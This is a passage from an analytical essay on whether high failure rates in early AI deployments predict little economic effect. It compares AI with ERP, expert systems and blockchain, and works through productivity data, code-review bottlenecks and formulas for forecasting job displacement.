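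If the six count as one, there are four candidates out of 16, or 25%, so the 20% starting probability in the third illustration is not absurd. But the study ranks technologies by how promising they looked in 2019 and does not record how often their early projects failed. Without both pieces of information for the same list, the two percentages in Bayes' rule remain guesses.

The result also depends on what counts as one technology. If all of AI counts as one, it failed in the 1980s and succeeded decades later, which could be a precedent for patience. But the later success came from machine learning, which works by a different method from expert systems. Expert systems, counted separately, did not recover, and a company that had kept its old rules for 30 years would have gained little from the success of machine learning.

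### Failures that experience can cure

The causes of failure are more informative than the number of failures. Some causes are organisational, such as staff who don't trust the system, company data in poor order, or a manager's choice of an unsuitable task. Another attempt with the same technology can succeed once the company has dealt with these problems. Other failures come from the limits of the technology, and a company will run into the same limits if it tries again, however much it has learned.

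If most early failures are organisational, the failure rate should drop as companies gain experience and copy each other, but if most are technical, it should drop only when the technology improves. That may happen. Factory owners who found electricity too expensive in 1895 could buy it much more cheaply 20 years later. Expert systems had less room to improve, because somebody always had to write their rules by hand.

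The blockchain consortia do not fit neatly into either category. Sutter told Wass that the problem was the commercial model, not the technology. In his view, banks had designed the product to solve their own problems, and their corporate customers did not want it. That is an organisational failure, and a company can learn from it, as Marco Polo tried to do by selling a different product directly to those customers. But the design also required a whole industry to join a single network, and one bank could not overcome that by training its staff or cleaning up its data.

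Some companies solved their problems by dropping blockchain. Komgo, a network for financing trade in commodities such as oil, found that its members already had a reason to trust the records, because they had signed contracts they would rely on in any dispute. It switched to a simpler system and stayed in business. Komgo would correctly count as a success in a survey of companies and as a failure in a survey of blockchain projects.

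People explaining their own failures may also prefer causes that put the blame elsewhere. A supplier would rather blame its customers' organisation than its own product, while a manager may prefer to blame the product. An outside review like the one the Australian exchange commissioned is more reliable, but few companies publish one.

### Better early signals

Repeat purchases are among the most useful signals. A company may run its first project out of curiosity or fear of missing out, but by the second contract it has some experience of what it is buying. Many of We.trade's shareholders sent a clear signal in 2020 when they decided not to invest again, and the company had to cut about half its staff. It closed two years later. Repeat purchases can mislead when customers are locked in, like companies that run on an ERP package.

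A related signal is whether people keep using a system after the trial ends and nobody is encouraging them. Member or licence counts are a poor substitute. TradeLens claimed more than 200 members and we.trade signed up 16 banks in 15 countries, but the share of ordinary transactions that went through each network would have been more revealing. At Contour, banks prepared letters of credit on the new network but still carried out the transactions through SWIFT, the messaging system they had used since the 1970s.

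The cost per success depends on both the failure rate and the cost of each project. In the first illustration, 100 projects cost 100 units and produced five successes, so each success cost 20. If projects become half as expensive and 95% still fail, each success costs 10. The technology has become twice as good an investment with no change in the failure rate. But if the failure rate falls to 90% while projects become three times as expensive, each success costs 30, even though a company could report the lower failure rate as progress.

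A technology may succeed in one sector because of something peculiar to that sector, so whether it spreads to others also matters. Goldfarb and colleagues measured spread with a Gini coefficient, which is zero if job advertisements for a technology are distributed evenly across industries and close to one if they are all in the same industry. They also counted advertisements for research jobs and measured how widely these were spread, as a sign that the technology was prompting inventions in many industries. These measures helped predict how many patents each technology would produce five years later, even after allowing for its earlier patents.

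However, machine learning would have failed the same test in 2010, when few industries were hiring for it. Its commercial potential became clear only in 2012, after a breakthrough in image recognition. The test can identify a technology that is already spreading, but failing it doesn't mean a technology won't spread later.

Judging a technology only by how many areas it reaches can also be too generous. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published accounts of 440 working systems in almost every area of business, some of which had cut tasks from days to minutes. That breadth made expert systems look like a general-purpose technology, but they lacked volume (about 31 published systems a year over 14 years) and continuing improvement.

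Hiring is another clue to whether a technology will last. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) found that companies at first hire mainly highly skilled people to work with a new technology. The average skill level of the new jobs falls as the technology matures, as one would expect when ordinary staff can use it without a specialist's help. Many expert systems seem never to have reached that stage. Because the study concentrates on disruptive technologies, it does not show how often the same pattern appears in technologies that later fade.

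### When a failure rate would be informative

A failure rate would be most informative if it stayed high as companies gained experience. Repeating the same survey question every year isn't enough to establish this. Suppose 100 companies try a technology in the first year and 90% fail. In the second year, only 70% of those companies fail, but 300 newcomers join them and 90% of the newcomers fail. The overall rate falls only to 85%, even though experience has helped the original companies a great deal.

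Researchers would have to compare companies' first attempts with their second and third attempts at similar tasks. A company that has learned to process invoices with AI may move on to negotiating contracts, and its failure rate could stay the same because it keeps attempting harder tasks.

If the least capable companies quit after their first failure, third attempts will succeed more often than first attempts even if nobody has learned anything. A failure rate that stays flat across attempts is therefore stronger evidence that companies aren't learning, because the departure of the weakest ones should have lowered it.

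Suppose that third attempts at the same task fail as often as first attempts for 20% of transformative technologies and 70% of the others. These percentages are invented too, but a gap like this is plausible because it is hard for a technology to change the economy if its users never get better at using it. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who began with a 20% probability that a technology is transformative and then saw this pattern should lower that probability to about 7%, whereas the ordinary early failure rate lowered it only to 19%.

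The evidence would also have to cover a period in which the technology improved substantially, because experience may not help much before that improvement, as was probably the case with electric motors in the 1890s. For AI, researchers would need to compare attempts at the same tasks with 2024 models and with 2026 models.

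## How AI deployment differs and what output data show

OpenAI has made roughly this comparison for its own researchers, who hand much of their work to AI agents that write and run code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, on assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate of agents working without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% by October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

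The tasks differed between the two months. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so part of the rise could come from people learning what to delegate. This matters to other companies because they get better models from their suppliers but have to learn for themselves which tasks to delegate.

Doubling a success rate can more than double its value. If someone has to check every result and redo the failures by hand, then on average:

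time saved per task = (success rate × time by hand) − time spent checking

Suppose a task takes three hours by hand and half an hour to check. Delegating it saves 11 minutes at a 23% success rate and 53 minutes at 46%. If checking takes 45 minutes, delegating loses 4 minutes at the lower rate and saves 38 at the higher one. The agents still fail more than half the time in October, so a survey would still show most attempts failing after the agents had become worth using.

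Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training for problems, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Few companies have staff who know the technology as well as OpenAI's researchers, so success rates elsewhere may change more slowly.

### AI and ERP compared

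The argument from precedent holds only if AI resembles 1990s business software "in the ways that matter". Several differences bear on whether it does. For example, no ERP customer could expect its software to become twice as dependable within seven months.

Some of the best evidence on AI deployment comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened.

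| | ERP in the 1990s | AI in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | About $15 million | At the software company, $42 per developer per month at first, $856 nine months later |
| Time | 21 months to install, 31 months to the first benefits | First gains when a developer starts using the tools; ten months to double output |
| Reorganisation | Needed from the start | Optional at first, needed for larger gains |
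| Who decides | Senior managers, for everyone | Often each employee |
| Reliability | The same entry gives the same result | Results vary, so people have to check them |
| Improvement after purchase | Upgrades, which were harder if the company had altered the software | Three major new models in about five months |

The difference in cost between AI and ERP is smaller than it first looks. At $856 a month each, AI for 500 developers would cost about $5 million every year, a third of the cost of a $15 million ERP installation. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. It used the prices it charges customers, so its own costs may be lower. But a company can increase its AI spending gradually and stop if the results disappoint, whereas an ERP customer had to spend most of the $15 million before it could judge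 the results.

Once an accounts department moved to a new ERP system, every clerk also had to use it. At the software company, 113 of the 564 developers in the main analysis had no logged use of the AI tools, although the company paid for unlimited use. Some of them may have left before the company introduced the tools. Output roughly tripled among the quarter of users who relied on AI most, but did not rise among light users. Productive developers may use AI more, so the tools did not necessarily cause the whole gap.

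AI's clearest disadvantage is that it is less reliable. An ERP system with the right data and settings will calculate the same invoice correctly every time, and companies do most of the work of getting it right before the system goes live. An AI agent may do the same task well one day and badly the next, so companies have to keep checking its work for as long as they use it.

### Adoption and spending

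AI is already more widely used than ERP was at the end of the 1990s. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, published by America's National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 69% of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use AI. The figure comes from a survey of about 6,000 executives, nearly 90% of whom reported no effect on productivity. Teams at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, the German central bank and Macquarie University ran the survey between November 2025 and January 2026.

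Earlier official figures are much lower. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drew on a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 factories and found that 22.8% used any AI in 2021. Its measure of how intensively factories used AI was far lower. The gap between the two surveys doesn't measure growth in AI use, because they cover different businesses and different technologies. Generative AI had barely reached companies in 2021.

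Suppliers' records show that use has grown fast. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports more than a million business customers and seven million workplace subscriptions to ChatGPT. Weekly messages on its main business product rose about eightfold in a year. The average worker sent only 30% more messages, so most of the growth came from a roughly sixfold increase in the number of users (8 ÷ 1.3), although OpenAI presents it partly as evidence of deeper use.

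In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), executives said that businesses were spending billions of dollars to give their staff AI tools, but that most had not worked out what to do next. ERP customers could hardly have put off that planning, because installing the software forced them to decide how each department would work.

### Will AI's gains come faster?

People who expect AI to pay off faster than ERP can point out that it costs less to try. A company that can afford one ERP project every ten years can run dozens of AI pilots in a year and keep the few that work.

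They also expect projects that fail today to succeed with better models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since February 2026, the prediction error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025. Nobody knows how to convert this measure into business value, but it does not suggest that the models have peaked, which was Storm's view in 2025.

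Finally, AI can do some of the work of installing itself. Consultants accounted for about 60% of the cost of an ERP project, or $9 million of $15 million. If agents could do half of the consultants' work on a similar project today, the total cost would fall by 30%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) mentions such work at Anthropic, where the company's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then prompted an engineer to decide whether to deploy the repair.

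People can hold the opposing view without doubting the technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think "human and organizational change" will limit the pace of its effects more than the models' abilities will. In their example from medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They add that finding such a bottleneck should start the discussion, because people can redesign the institutions that cause it.

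They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks whose results are easy to verify, where it has improved rapidly. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Much of the work of reorganising a company is open-ended. An agent can move customer records from one database to another and test the result. But the aerospace company that had to merge four departments into one team for its ERP system would still have to decide who runs the team and who loses a job title.

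*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) describes companies where both views seem correct. Executives told Mollick that a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI in a year. This led to infighting and confusion about how to coordinate everyone else, rather than a company-wide boom. Mollick argues that current AI products help one person at a time, so a company with 10,000 users has 10,000 private accounts. The executives' reports are impressions, and nobody has measured the hundredfold gains.

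If the pace of gains depends mainly on the models, output should jump after each major release at every company that uses them. If it depends mainly on organisations, gains should vary more between companies and be smallest at old ones with established ways of working.

### One company's attempt to double its output

The company that He and colleagues describe measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. The company reached its target in ten months.

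AI may not have caused the whole increase. The study covers 802 developers over 28 months and compares each person's output before and after they began using AI with that of coworkers whose use had not changed. He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods give estimates of only about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they treat the rapid rise in early 2026 as a general trend.

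Management's order to use AI mattered less than each developer's actual use of it. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with accumulated use.

The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

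The extra output cost little in software. If AI was responsible for 46% more pull requests, about 14 of the 44 each month were extra, at a cost of $61 each. A developer who costs the company $12,000 a month and produces 21 pull requests costs it about $570 for each one. (The $12,000 is an assumption, and the $61 leaves out one of the two AI tools.)

The larger burden fell on the people who review the code. Pull requests across the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company coped by automating reviews, and the share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%.

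The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but this measure would miss problems that take years to appear. Automated review may not solve the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, found that nearly all the developers had some experience of AI review and that many still struggled with review volume.

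The evidence on new models is mixed. He and colleagues found no significant extra gain for AI users after any of three major model releases. But after the last one, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. The age of the code made a clearer difference. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance.

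### From code to finished software

A pull request is only one step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured the later steps, using records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as a person types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete tasks alone.

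| Measure | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI raised programmers' output by 1,630%, 180% or 30%, depending on how output is measured. He and colleagues' company set its target for pull requests, which are two rows above releases in the table, so its releases may have grown much less than its pull requests.

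Demirer and colleagues found that the effects rose with major model launches, whereas He and colleagues did not. Demirer and colleagues also had a far larger sample. However, developers may take up AI just as they start a busy period, which would make its effect look larger than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by repeating the analysis with coding tools that do not use AI.

Evidence of AI's effect is even weaker in customers' use of software. Since mid-2025, more new apps have appeared in three of the four online marketplaces studied, with little change in the fourth. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps are poor or customers need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies write for their own use, which is the kind most like ERP and could be doing better.

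### How a task gain shrinks

Some of this shrinkage occurs because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours, of which 40 go into writing code and 60 into planning, review and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the feature takes about 74 hours (40 ÷ 2.8 + 60), and the same team can produce 35% more features. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 67% more.

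Suppose that software developers make up 10% of the company's staff, and that the company does not need any more features. It can save 26% of its developers' time, which is 2.6% of all staff time. A 180% gain in one task has produced a gain of less than 3% for the company, even though nothing went wrong. The gain is smaller still if staff do not use the saved time well.

Demirer and colleagues describe the bottleneck with an elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily more of one input can replace another. At zero, extra code is useless without extra human work to review and release it. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that end of the scale. Suppose code and human effort count equally, and both start at 1:

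output = [½ × code^(−3) + ½ × effort^(−3)]^(−1/3)

The −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. With the same human effort, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once code has grown 2.8 times, a better coding agent would therefore add almost nothing to output unless it could also take over some of the reviewing and releasing. Agents have begun to do so, and the bottleneck could ease quickly if people come to trust them with that work.

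OpenAI expects the same effect in its own work. Its September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, says overall progress will probably lag behind its measures of coding and experiments because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### AI in American factories

Software companies have little physical equipment to rearrange, unlike the factories studied in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 and almost a decade of performance data. Most of the AI in these factories was older technology, such as software that spots defects in photographs of products.

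Factories that used more AI were at first less productive. An increase in use of one standard deviation on the researchers' index was associated with 1.3% lower total factor productivity (TFP). A second method, meant to isolate AI's effect, gives a loss of about 44%. That estimate applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had people with the right skills. McElheran and colleagues do not think well-prepared adopters had losses nearly that large.

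The losses were real, unlike the purely statistical dip a J-curve can produce. Stocks of half-finished goods grew, and profits fell. Older factories did worst, and about half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had been working well. Perhaps managers thought the new system had made these practices unnecessary.

Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger factories, the same moderate increase in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. But this result covers only businesses that survived the bad years. The study also lacked data on when each factory adopted AI, so it could not measure how long the losses lasted.

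Losses at a factory that uses AI may also overstate the loss to its parent company. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories without AI were 40% more productive if they belonged to a company that used it elsewhere. This estimate comes from the same method as the 44% loss and is probably just as unrepresentative. If even a small part of the gain is real, a survey of individual factories would record failures at companies that were gaining overall.

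These gains have not shown up in the sector as a whole. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that productivity in American manufacturing has grown by 0.3% a year since the end of 2019. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, it fell by 0.1%.

### National productivity in 2026

The figures for the wider economy are much better. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest in six years. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked did not rise. The first estimate, published a month earlier, had been 3.6%.

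A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. This one accounted for about half of the year's 2.4% productivity growth, and the rate in the quarter before was 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, up from 1.5% in the 12 years before, but that is only about the average since 1947 (2.2%) and well below the 3.1% of the 1995–2004 surge.

How much of the growth in US worker productivity AI explains is in dispute. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that economists and policymakers expect the boom in AI spending to bring significant gains. Defenders of the J-curve, such as Syverson, would add that official figures may miss some of what companies are building. But Demirer and colleagues cite work by Daron Acemoglu and Charles Jones, who argue that even large gains in single tasks do not necessarily raise total output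 in proportion.

The timing suggests that AI's contribution is still small. Productivity grew by 2.4% in the latest year, hardly faster than the average of 2.2% a year between 2019 and 2024. ChatGPT did not exist for the first three years of that period. AI probably doesn't account for the full 0.9 percentage points by which the latest figure exceeds the old rate of 1.5%, because growth was nearly as fast before companies used much AI. The pandemic distorted the early figures, so the comparison is rough.

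User reports also point to a modest effect. In a survey of 9,000 workers at OpenAI's business customers, respondents said ChatGPT saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it. If all seven million workplace subscriptions were American and used every day, the time saved would equal about 0.5% of the hours worked by some 160 million US employees. The true figure for those subscriptions must be lower, since many are abroad, but the calculation leaves out other suppliers and everything AI does without a person operating it. It also uses figures from late 2025, and the models and the number of users have changed a lot since.

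The executives' forecast of a 1.4% productivity gain over three years is similar, at just under half a percentage point a year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the survey, reports that firms expect AI to raise their output by only 0.8%, with the rest of the gain coming from a smaller workforce. The surge of 1995 to 2004 added about 1.6 points a year to the growth rate of the previous two decades, so the gain executives expect would be less than a third as large. The executives answered before the rapid improvements of 2026, and few managers in 1995 would have predicted the surge that followed.

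### Which parts of the analogy hold

AI most resembles ERP in what a company must change before it benefits. Old factories lost the most from AI and old code gained the least, as one would expect if established ways of working are the main obstacle. The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in code review at He and colleagues' company, where faster programmers were of limited use until the company changed how it checked their work. On this point the evidence favours Kapoor and colleagues, although both they and their opponents could cite the mixed results on new models.

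The gains from AI are also as uneven as those from ERP were. Companies that bought more software after ERP pulled far ahead of those that didn't, and heavy users of AI have pulled far ahead of light users. In both cases, some of the gap probably existed before the technology arrived.

Failure rates for ERP and AI projects aren't directly comparable, because the losses can differ so much in size. A failed ERP project cost a company millions of dollars and perhaps a Christmas season's sales, while a failed AI pilot may mean that five people spent a month on it and stopped. AI could therefore fail more often than ERP and still be the better investment.

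The ERP timetable is also a poor guide to AI. Developers at the company He and colleagues studied produced more as soon as they started using AI, so a normal delay doesn't explain why a software team would see no gains after 31 months. A factory that has to rearrange its production line around AI may well need that long.

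## From deployment failure to forecasts of job loss

A forecast of displacement (the loss of tasks or jobs to a technology, before counting new work created elsewhere) requires four numbers. The success rate of deployments is only one of them:

gross displacement = share of work exposed × share of firms deploying × share of deployments that succeed × labour saved per success

Work counts as exposed if AI could do it or greatly speed it up. Suppose 40% of all working hours are exposed, 70% of firms deploy AI, 25% of deployments succeed, and each success saves 30% of the labour on the work it covers. Gross displacement is then 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 2.1% of all hours. With about 160 million employees in the United States, this equals about 3.4 million jobs.

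The table repeats the calculation for three success rates, with low, middle and high assumptions for the other terms.

| Exposed, deploying, labour saved | 5% succeed | 25% succeed | 70% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 20%, 35%, 15% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Middle: 40%, 70%, 30% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| High: 60%, 90%, 60% | 1.6% | 8.1% | 22.7% |

Displacement increases by a factor of 14 from the first column to the last, and by a factor of about 31 from the top row to the bottom. Someone who expects 95% of deployments to fail can therefore, without contradiction, predict more displacement (1.6%) than someone who expects only 30% to fail (0.7%).

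To forecast the change in total employment, one also has to subtract the work that AI creates:

net job loss = gross displacement − labour for new demand − labour for new tasks

AI creates new demand when it makes a product cheaper and people buy more of it. It also creates new tasks, such as checking its output. Both come mostly from deployments that work, so a higher failure rate reduces job creation as well as job loss. If the new work replaces 70% of the lost hours, the net loss in the middle row is 0.1%, 0.6% or 1.8%. If it replaces more than 100%, successful deployments raise employment, so a high failure rate means fewer jobs.

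### Putting a survey figure into the formula

NANDA's 5% is a share of all organisations, including those that never ran a pilot, so it should not be used as the third term. A forecaster who multiplies NANDA's 20% for deployment by its 5% for success gets 1%, when the correct figure is 5%.

Surveys also count projects or companies rather than the hours of work that the formula requires. A successful deployment in a call centre with 2,000 employees displaces more labour than one that covers five lawyers. And since companies can try again after a failure, successful deployments may eventually cover a share of work much larger than the share of first attempts that succeed.

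Finally, a project's success or failure does not establish whether it saved labour. A better advertising tool may raise profits without shrinking the marketing department. The company in Larsen and Myers's ERP case abandoned its system, so a researcher who counted abandoned systems as failures would have counted this one, even though most of the company's accounting jobs had gone.

### Acemoglu's estimate

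In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published one of the best-known low estimates of AI's economic effect. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* uses a formula much like the one above, but for productivity instead of jobs. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. Acemoglu estimates a gain of no more than 0.66% over ten years.

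*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains how the share of tasks is calculated. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and 23% of those can feasibly be automated, or 4.6% of all tasks. For the total to reach 0.66%, the average cost saving must be about 14%.

This calculation assumes that companies could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within the ten years, and it includes no failure rate. A company that fails to automate its invoices in 2025 but succeeds in 2031 counts in full, so a 2025 survey is relevant only if it changes one's view of what will be profitable by 2034. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It may be too low for language models, which companies can use without installing cameras. If the true share were 46%, the gain would double to about 1.3%.

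Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years. It excludes tasks that become profitable to automate after that, so people can accept his figure and still expect a large effect by 2050.

Displacement would also be modest on these assumptions. Even if AI did all the feasible tasks without human help, it would displace at most 4.6% of work, or about 7 million American jobs.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* mainly objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. Including something like faster scientific research can only raise a forecast of output. The effect on a forecast of jobs is less clear, because new products need workers but also replace older products that other people make.

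### How other forecasts differ

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate as a 1.1% to 1.6% increase in US GDP over ten years. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh contrasts Acemoglu's work with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7% over the same period. The Goldman Sachs figure is roughly four to six times as large, although it covers the whole world rather than just the United States.

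Some of the disagreement is about exposure. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that 40% of labour income is exposed to automation by generative AI, almost twice Acemoglu's figure, even though it counts a task as unexposed if AI could do less than half of it. If Acemoglu's other two numbers stayed the same, the higher exposure would nearly double the productivity gain. Penn Wharton also assumes that much of the exposed work will not be profitable to automate.

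Job forecasts differ mainly in how quickly they assume companies will adopt AI. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey Global Institute report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that 11 million American workers in declining occupations may need to move to new jobs, with a range of 6 million to 16 million depending on the pace of adoption and its effect on demand for labour. It also projects that the economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but the people who lose the old jobs may not be able to do the new ones. The report estimates that only about one in seven of the 11 million could move with little or no retraining.

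*How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) discusses three scenarios that Anthropic published for the American job market. It raises a much more drastic possibility, the loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years. The formula gives about 20% if, for example, 80% of office work is exposed, 90% of firms deploy AI, 70% of deployments succeed and each success saves 40% of the labour.

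If only 5% of deployments ever succeeded and nobody tried again, AI could displace no more than 5% of office workers, even if it could do all office work, every firm deployed it and each success replaced every worker involved. This is the strongest argument from the failure figures against forecasts of mass job loss, but it holds only if the failures are permanent.

The executives whose survey responses implied little effect so far expected a 0.7% cut in employment over three years. In the middle row of the table, a success rate of only about 8% would produce a cut that size, before any new work offsets it.

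### Hiring decisions based on expectations

Managers decide how many people to hire based on what they think AI will do, so jobs can disappear before a deployment succeeds. The formula is based on the assumption that they disappear afterward.

In *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, published by the personnel software company BambooHR, Gad Levanon argues that employers expect AI to automate many entry-level jobs soon, so they see no reason to train a graduate now. Levanon is chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. As a hypothetical example, a new graduate might cost a company $30,000 more than they produce in the first year and earn it $15,000 a year after that, so the company breaks even after three years. If its managers think AI will do the job in two years, they expect to lose $15,000 and don't hire, even if they have never run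 an AI project and turn out to be wrong.

Forecasts of job loss from AI are often wrong, at least about the timing. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two years of a McKinsey survey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. A year later, 14% said that it had, and two thirds reported little or no change. The respondents may not have been the same people, and a company that avoided hiring because of AI may not have counted that as a reduction.

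Staff who use AI outside official projects can also affect hiring. If a team works faster using personal AI accounts, its manager may not replace the next person who leaves. The company would then record one fewer job but no successful AI deployment.

### Klarna's cuts and rehiring

Both sides of the argument often cite Klarna, a Swedish company that offers payment services and credit to online shoppers. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had reduced its staff by about 40%, partly because of its investment in AI. According to Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), he also attributed the reduction to a hiring freeze and normal staff turnover.

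A hiring freeze can produce a fall of that size by itself. If 15% of a company's staff leave each year and it replaces nobody, it will be 39% smaller after three years (1 − 0.85³). The company may then need AI to handle the work, but the jobs disappear even if AI can't do it.

Klarna has since turned back to human staff. International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) lists Klarna and the carmaker Ford among companies rehiring because their AI systems had not delivered the expected results. Karaca's *Şirketlerin "insansız çalışma" hayali duvara çarptı* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper *Dünya*, reports that Meta backed away from planned layoffs after AI failed to bring the efficiency it had expected.

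Rehiring shows that a company cut too many jobs, but not how many of them it has restored. A company that goes from 1,000 employees to 600 and then hires 50 has restored an eighth of the jobs it cut. A news report could accurately say either that the company replaced workers with AI or that it regretted doing so.

Klarna's case also shows why job losses and project success can move in opposite directions for a time. If managers cut staff before they know whether the technology works, and it then disappoints them, they have to hire again. A high failure rate may so accompany falling employment in one year and rising employment in the next. People who lost their jobs may not get them back, since the company can hire others or offer worse terms.

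### Successful deployments that need more people

Suppose a translation agency uses AI to cut the labour in each document by 20% and lowers its prices. The deployment is equally successful however many more documents customers then order, but the agency needs 12% fewer hours if they order 10% more (0.80 × 1.10 = 0.88), the same number of hours as before if they order 25% more, and 20% more hours if they order 50% more.

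One agency's result is a poor guide to the whole industry, because some of its extra orders may come from rivals. The industry keeps its jobs only if customers as a group buy enough additional translation. Lower prices can increase demand sharply when a product has been too expensive for most uses, but a company that already translates everything it needs will not order more.

### Employment in the surge of 1995 to 2004

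American unemployment fell in the first years of the last productivity surge, from 5.6% in 1995 to 4.0% in 2000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output per hour was growing much faster than before, but demand grew quickly enough for companies to employ more people in total.

Unemployment then rose to 6.0% by 2003, during the years when productivity grew fastest. The 2001 recession and companies' cost-cutting both contributed. Unemployment can therefore fall or rise while productivity grows rapidly, depending largely on how fast demand is growing.

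Meanwhile, some kinds of work had been shrinking for decades. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and non-routine tasks, which require judgement, persuasion or problem-solving. A computer can take over a bookkeeper's routine task of adding up columns and help a manager with the non-routine task of deciding what to do about the total.

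They combined descriptions of what people did in each occupation with employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster also shifted faster from routine clerical and manual work to non-routine mental work. These shifts could explain about 60% of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations, which job titles alone would not reveal. For example, secretaries stopped retyping drafts and took on other duties.

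Routine work was already declining by the 1970s, long before most companies had ERP, and it kept declining through the 1990s. The high failure rates of software projects therefore did not protect clerical workers.

Total employment and employment in a single occupation need separate forecasts. Suppose clerical jobs make up 10% of employment and shrink by 3% a year, while all other jobs grow by 1% a year. After ten years, 26% of the clerical jobs are gone, but total employment is almost 7% higher. Forecasts of "no job crisis" and of the loss of a quarter of clerical jobs would both have been right.

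### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of AI's effect on American jobs shows a similar contrast between total employment and employment in one group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in each month. The paper ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

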